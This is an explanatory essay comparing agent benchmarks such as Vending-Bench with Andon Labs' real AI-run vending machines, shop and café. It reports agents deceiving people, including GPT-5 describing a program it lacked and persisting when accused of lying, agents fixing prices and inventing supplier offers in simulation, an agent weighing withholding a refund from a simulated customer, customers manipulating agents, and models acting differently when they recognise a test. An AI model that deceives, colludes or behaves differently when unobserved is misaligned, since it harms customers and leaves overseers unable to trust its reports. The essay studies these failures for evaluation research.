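Even a perfect audit can only make a score accurate for the tasks in the benchmark. SWE-bench tasks begin with a written report of a fault that a developer later fixed and tested. A maintainer's job also includes deciding which reports matter, planning new features and noticing faults that nobody has reported. Reviewing agents' fixes more carefully doesn't show how well they would do these other parts of the job, just as correcting the value of vans in Tailorshop wouldn't show whether good players can run real companies.

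Suppose that an audited benchmark shows that an agent does acceptable work on 80 per cent of reported faults, and that such faults make up 30 per cent of a developer's tasks. The agent's success rate across the whole job could then be anywhere from

*0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent*

if it fails at everything else, to 24 + 70 = 94 per cent if it succeeds at everything else. To narrow that range, someone has to give the agent the other work.

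## AI agents running simulated shops and real ones

Since 2025, Andon Labs has put language models in charge of real vending machines, a shop and a café, where they do much of the work that a benchmark leaves out. It has also tested them on the simulated vending machine in Vending-Bench. This is agent research's closest equivalent to studying how Tailorshop players perform in their jobs, though Danner and colleagues studied 158 employees and Andon Labs has studied only a few businesses.

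### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to customers on Slack. The customers were real, but the supply side was partly simulated. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose e-mail tool couldn't send real messages.

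The shop lost money, mostly through simple mistakes. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, which caused its steepest loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

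The agent gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. If an item costs the shop $2.40 and normally sells for $3, this discount lowers the price to $2.25 and turns a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss. After an employee questioned the policy, the agent announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next day it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earlier done something similar in the simulation, where it tried to contact the FBI over a $2 daily fee.

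Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

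A second agent acted as chief executive and seems to have helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it started, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

No one can say how much of the improvement came from the better models, because Anthropic also changed the tools, the instructions and the number of machines over the same months. Many employees who used the shop had also grown tired of pressing the agent for deals. In a sandbox, a tester could run the old model with the new tools to separate these effects.

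The agents still needed a lot of help. They were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions for January until an employee told them about a 1958 US law that bans such deals. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeping agent offered an employee $10 an hour to work as a security officer, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test a machine. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

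### Machines in other offices

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms up to August 2025. Andon Labs used six language models to run them. More than 500 people used the machines, and total sales were over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in.

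The worst example was a "happy hour" that Claude Sonnet 4 set up to increase sales, offering $50 of store credit for $1. One customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. The customer ended up with about $49,000 of credit without paying anything. During the same promotion, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Andon Labs counts the credit as a direct loss of $49,000, but credit costs a shop money only when someone spends it. The agent later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders from the promotion.

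Agents also invented information to satisfy the people they were talking to. When an Andon Labs employee asked GPT-5 how it ordered from Amazon, it described a program it didn't have, including its name and inputs. It still claimed to have the program when the employee accused it of lying.

In most of these offices, people tried to trick the agent several times a day. Andon Labs values this as safety testing but admits it makes the setting less realistic. Customers in an ordinary office would probably try less hard to trick the agent, so it might lose less there than these results suggest.

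Andon Labs now considers office vending too easy, a change it says took less than a year (Fortune, 2026). Co-founder Petersson said in his 2026 talk that the machines "kind of worked" about six months after a poor start. He gave no profit figures for them, so it is hard to tell how well they worked or how much help they still needed.

### A shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop run by an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave the agent $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. The agent designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired staff. The shop sells books, candles, games and prints, and the agent watches it through security cameras.

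Accounts differ on how much the agent runs by itself. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day and turning to its human "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. But a clerk told a reporter that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while the AI kept a checklist. The clerk also called the agent a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

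By September, about $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, and revenue was far below what the model cost to run. The shop had lost about $8,000 a month on average, though some of the early spending probably went on fitting it out. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports an early ordering mistake, and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports problems with staff schedules. The agent also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to pick it up.

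The agent had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. When an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, the agent only gave warnings and arranged training for months. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. It recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Without the reminder, the agent might not have acted at all, so the dismissal is poor evidence that it can manage staff alone.

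Andon Labs formally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay. This protects them from the agent's mistakes, but it also removes a problem an independent shop would face, since its employees might leave if the manager ran out of money.

### A café in Stockholm

The Stockholm café opened on 18 April 2026, managed by an agent that ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent arranged utilities and permits, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and ordered supplies, while human baristas made the coffee. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that an Andon Labs employee lived or worked nearby but rarely visited.

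Many of the agent's mistakes involved supplies. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. It also bought thousands of rubber gloves. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered none, so the café had no sandwiches. Futurism reports Andon Labs' explanation that old orders had dropped out of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to PC Gamer, the agent also often messaged the baristas outside their working hours.

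Reports of the café's finances are hard to reconcile because they clearly measure different things. PBS reports sales of more than $5,700 in the first weeks and less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, with much of the spending going on one-time setup costs. Nextgov/FCW reports that the balance fell from 300,000 to 18,486 kronor in under three months. Petersson put the loss under Gemini at 6,000, without naming the currency, and his chart of the café's profits leaves out fixed costs. Only Petersson's figure comes close to isolating the agent's day-to-day trading.

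Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 after a few months, partly because Gemini had given a customer a 99 per cent discount. GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate, and about a month later the café seemed to be doing better. But GPT-5.5 also refused to give a free item to someone who claimed to have 17,000 followers and offered to promote the café to them. Petersson thought the offer might have been a good deal.

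GPT-5.5 made a more revealing mistake when Andon Labs asked it to justify the café's opening hours. It concluded from the sales records that the current hours were best because it had made no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. People exploring a MicroDYN system learn what an input does by changing it, and the agent could have tested its hours the same way, by opening an hour earlier for a few weeks.

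The improvement did not make the café profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the day's revenue.

Demand was much higher in spring. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) estimates 50 to 80 customers a day, many of them curious about the AI. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports sales of over $4,000 in 14 days, or about $290 a day. If 50 customers came each day, they spent a little under $6 each, so ten purchases at that rate would bring in less than $60, about a fifth of the early daily revenue. Much of the drop in sales between April and November probably came from the end of the publicity, so comparing the two months could misleadingly make the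 second manager look far worse than the first.

### Comparing real results with simulated ones

The simulated scores below come from Andon Labs. The first is from the original Vending-Bench and the others are from the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard of September 2026, where the tenth-placed model averaged $7,343:

| Business | Model | Real result | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic office, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money | $2,218 for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
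| Anthropic offices, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 | Few weeks with a loss | Not in the top ten |
| San Francisco shop | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 fell to $60,000 in five months | Not in the top ten |
| Stockholm café | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lost 6,000 (currency not given) | Not in the top ten |
| Stockholm café | GPT-5.5 | Seemed better than Gemini | $7,524, ninth place |

GPT-5.5 offers the most direct comparison because it ran both a simulated business and a real one. In the simulation, it turned $500 into $7,524 on average. In Petersson's chart, the café's total profit was still negative after GPT-5.5 took over, but that total includes Gemini's losses. The amounts also aren't comparable because the businesses are too different. In the simulation, the machine's location costs $2 a day and there are no employees, while a café has to pay rent and wages.

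A buyer choosing a model only needs the simulation to rank models in the same order as real shops do, and the café provides only one pair to compare. GPT-5.5 was ninth in the simulation and Gemini 3.1 Pro was outside the top ten, so if Gemini scored lower, the simulation and the café put the two models in the same order. But two unrelated rankings would agree on a single pair half the time.

Training also affects the simulated ranking. Petersson reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on Vending-Bench 2 than Opus 4.7, and he attributes this to Anthropic dropping a part of training meant to teach business skills. If he is right, the score depends partly on specific preparation, much as the Berlin students' Tailorshop results depended on what they knew about the company. This is a problem only if the training teaches a model to handle simulated suppliers and customers but not real ones.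 Testing the same two models in real shops could settle that, but nobody has done so.

### Failures the simulation could have shown

Some of the failures in real shops involved tasks already in Vending-Bench. An agent in that simulation buys stock and sets prices, so it can sell below cost. It can also order too much or lose track of a delivery, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Over-ordering is easier to see in Vending-Bench 2, which no longer gives credit for unsold stock.

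Other failures needed things that the simulation didn't include:

- **Staff.** No simulated employee arrives late, ignores an instruction or receives messages on a day off.
- **Physical limits.** In the simulation, goods go from a storage space to a machine. The agent doesn't have to know whether the kitchen has a stove or how long a tomato keeps.
- **Customers who manipulate the agent.** The formula behind the simulated demand can't ask for a 99 per cent discount.
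- **The law.** A real contract can be illegal, and a real wage can be too low.

After running real machines, Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2, along with better tools for notes and reminders to address the forgetting. A related test, Vending-Bench Arena, adds other agents with competing machines at the same location. Vending-Bench 2 makes the supply side much harder to deal with, but in the offices the most damaging pressure came from customers who asked for discounts, free goods and credit. Refund demands cover only a small part of that pressure. An agent could therefore do well on Vending-Bench 2 by bargaining hard with suppliers and still give too much away to customers in a real shop.

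### When the agent thinks nobody is real

People and models may both behave differently when they believe that a setting is simulated. A Tailorshop player can dismiss all eight workers without anyone losing a job, and so may do it more readily than in a real company. In one simulation, according to Petersson, Claude Fable considered not paying a refund for a faulty product because the customer was simulated and nobody would be harmed.

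This makes simulated misconduct difficult to interpret. Petersson reports that agents in Vending-Bench, without being instructed to, agreed on prices with competitors and told suppliers about cheaper offers that didn't exist. They might do the same in a real business, or they might do it only because they take the simulation for a game. Either way, the profits raise the bank balance that serves as their score, while a real company might be fined for fixing prices. Recognising the simulation may also lower an agent's score, as Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and came only 12th, possibly because it suspected traps.

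Andon Labs is trying to combine real experience with repeated tests. It copies a real business at a chosen moment, including everything the agent has done and written so far, and continues the copy as a simulation. Petersson says this greatly reduces the signs that agents suspect they are being tested, especially in the first few turns.

The company used this method after Gemini, running one of its radio stations, agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. It replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90 per cent of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. A model that would play the song one time in ten would still refuse 25 times in a row in about 7 per cent of such tests:

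*0.9²⁵ = 0.07*

The result therefore distinguishes Grok from Opus very clearly but doesn't prove that Opus would never comply. The method also works best for a single decision. If Andon Labs copied the café and ran the copy for another year, it would have to simulate the customers, and the usual doubts about simulated customers would apply again.

### The case for testing agents in the open world

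An open-world evaluation gives an agent a real task outside a sandbox. The main argument for such tests is that designers can't list in advance everything that might go wrong. Someone designing a simulated shop probably wouldn't think to include a law on onion contracts or a café without a stove. Real tasks also have real outcomes, so an agent can't raise its result by exploiting a lenient grader. For example, a café can't make sandwiches if the bread doesn't arrive, even if the agent said it was on its way.

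Open-world evaluations can also show early what agents are becoming able to do. In Stockholm, an agent obtained permits and hired people, though it did not lease the premises or bake the bread. This would have been hard to believe from a benchmark score alone. A single success is enough to show that something is possible. When an agent fails, another model, better tools or a second attempt might still succeed, so a single failure is much weaker evidence that the task is impossible.

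The price is that nobody can repeat the test. Suppose that monthly profits vary between comparable shops with a standard deviation of $2,000, and that one agent is truly $1,000 a month better than another. For the gap to reach twice its standard error, each agent needs *n* shops, where

*1,000 = 2 × 2,000 × √(2/n)*

which gives 32 shops per agent. At $100,000 each, the 64 shops would need $6.4 million in starting money. Testers can run hundreds of simulated shops for a fraction of that.

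The lack of a human baseline is just as serious. The San Francisco shop has lost money, but a person with the same location, lease and budget might have too. Without that comparison, the losses show that the agent hasn't met its goal but not that it manages worse than a person would. Human help makes the agent's own contribution even harder to judge. If a clerk quietly ignores a bad instruction, the shop's results improve and the agent gets the credit.

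Much of the evidence also comes from Andon Labs. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes the company's main business as testing models for the leading AI companies before release. In September 2026 the company launched a platform that lets people hand their businesses over to agents, so it has a reason to make agents look capable. But funny failures bring it publicity, so its reports could be biased in either direction. It has published many embarrassing details, and reporters could check some of the figures because screens in the shop and the café show sales.

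Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. Andon Labs could log every human intervention and publish the accounts with rent, wages, setup and model costs listed separately. It could also alternate two models in the same café every few weeks, so that each ran it both with and without publicity. The periods would not be fully independent, because each model would inherit the other's stock, staff and mistakes, just as each month in the Tailorshop starts from the last. A human manager could take some of the turns to provide the baseline that the café now lacks.
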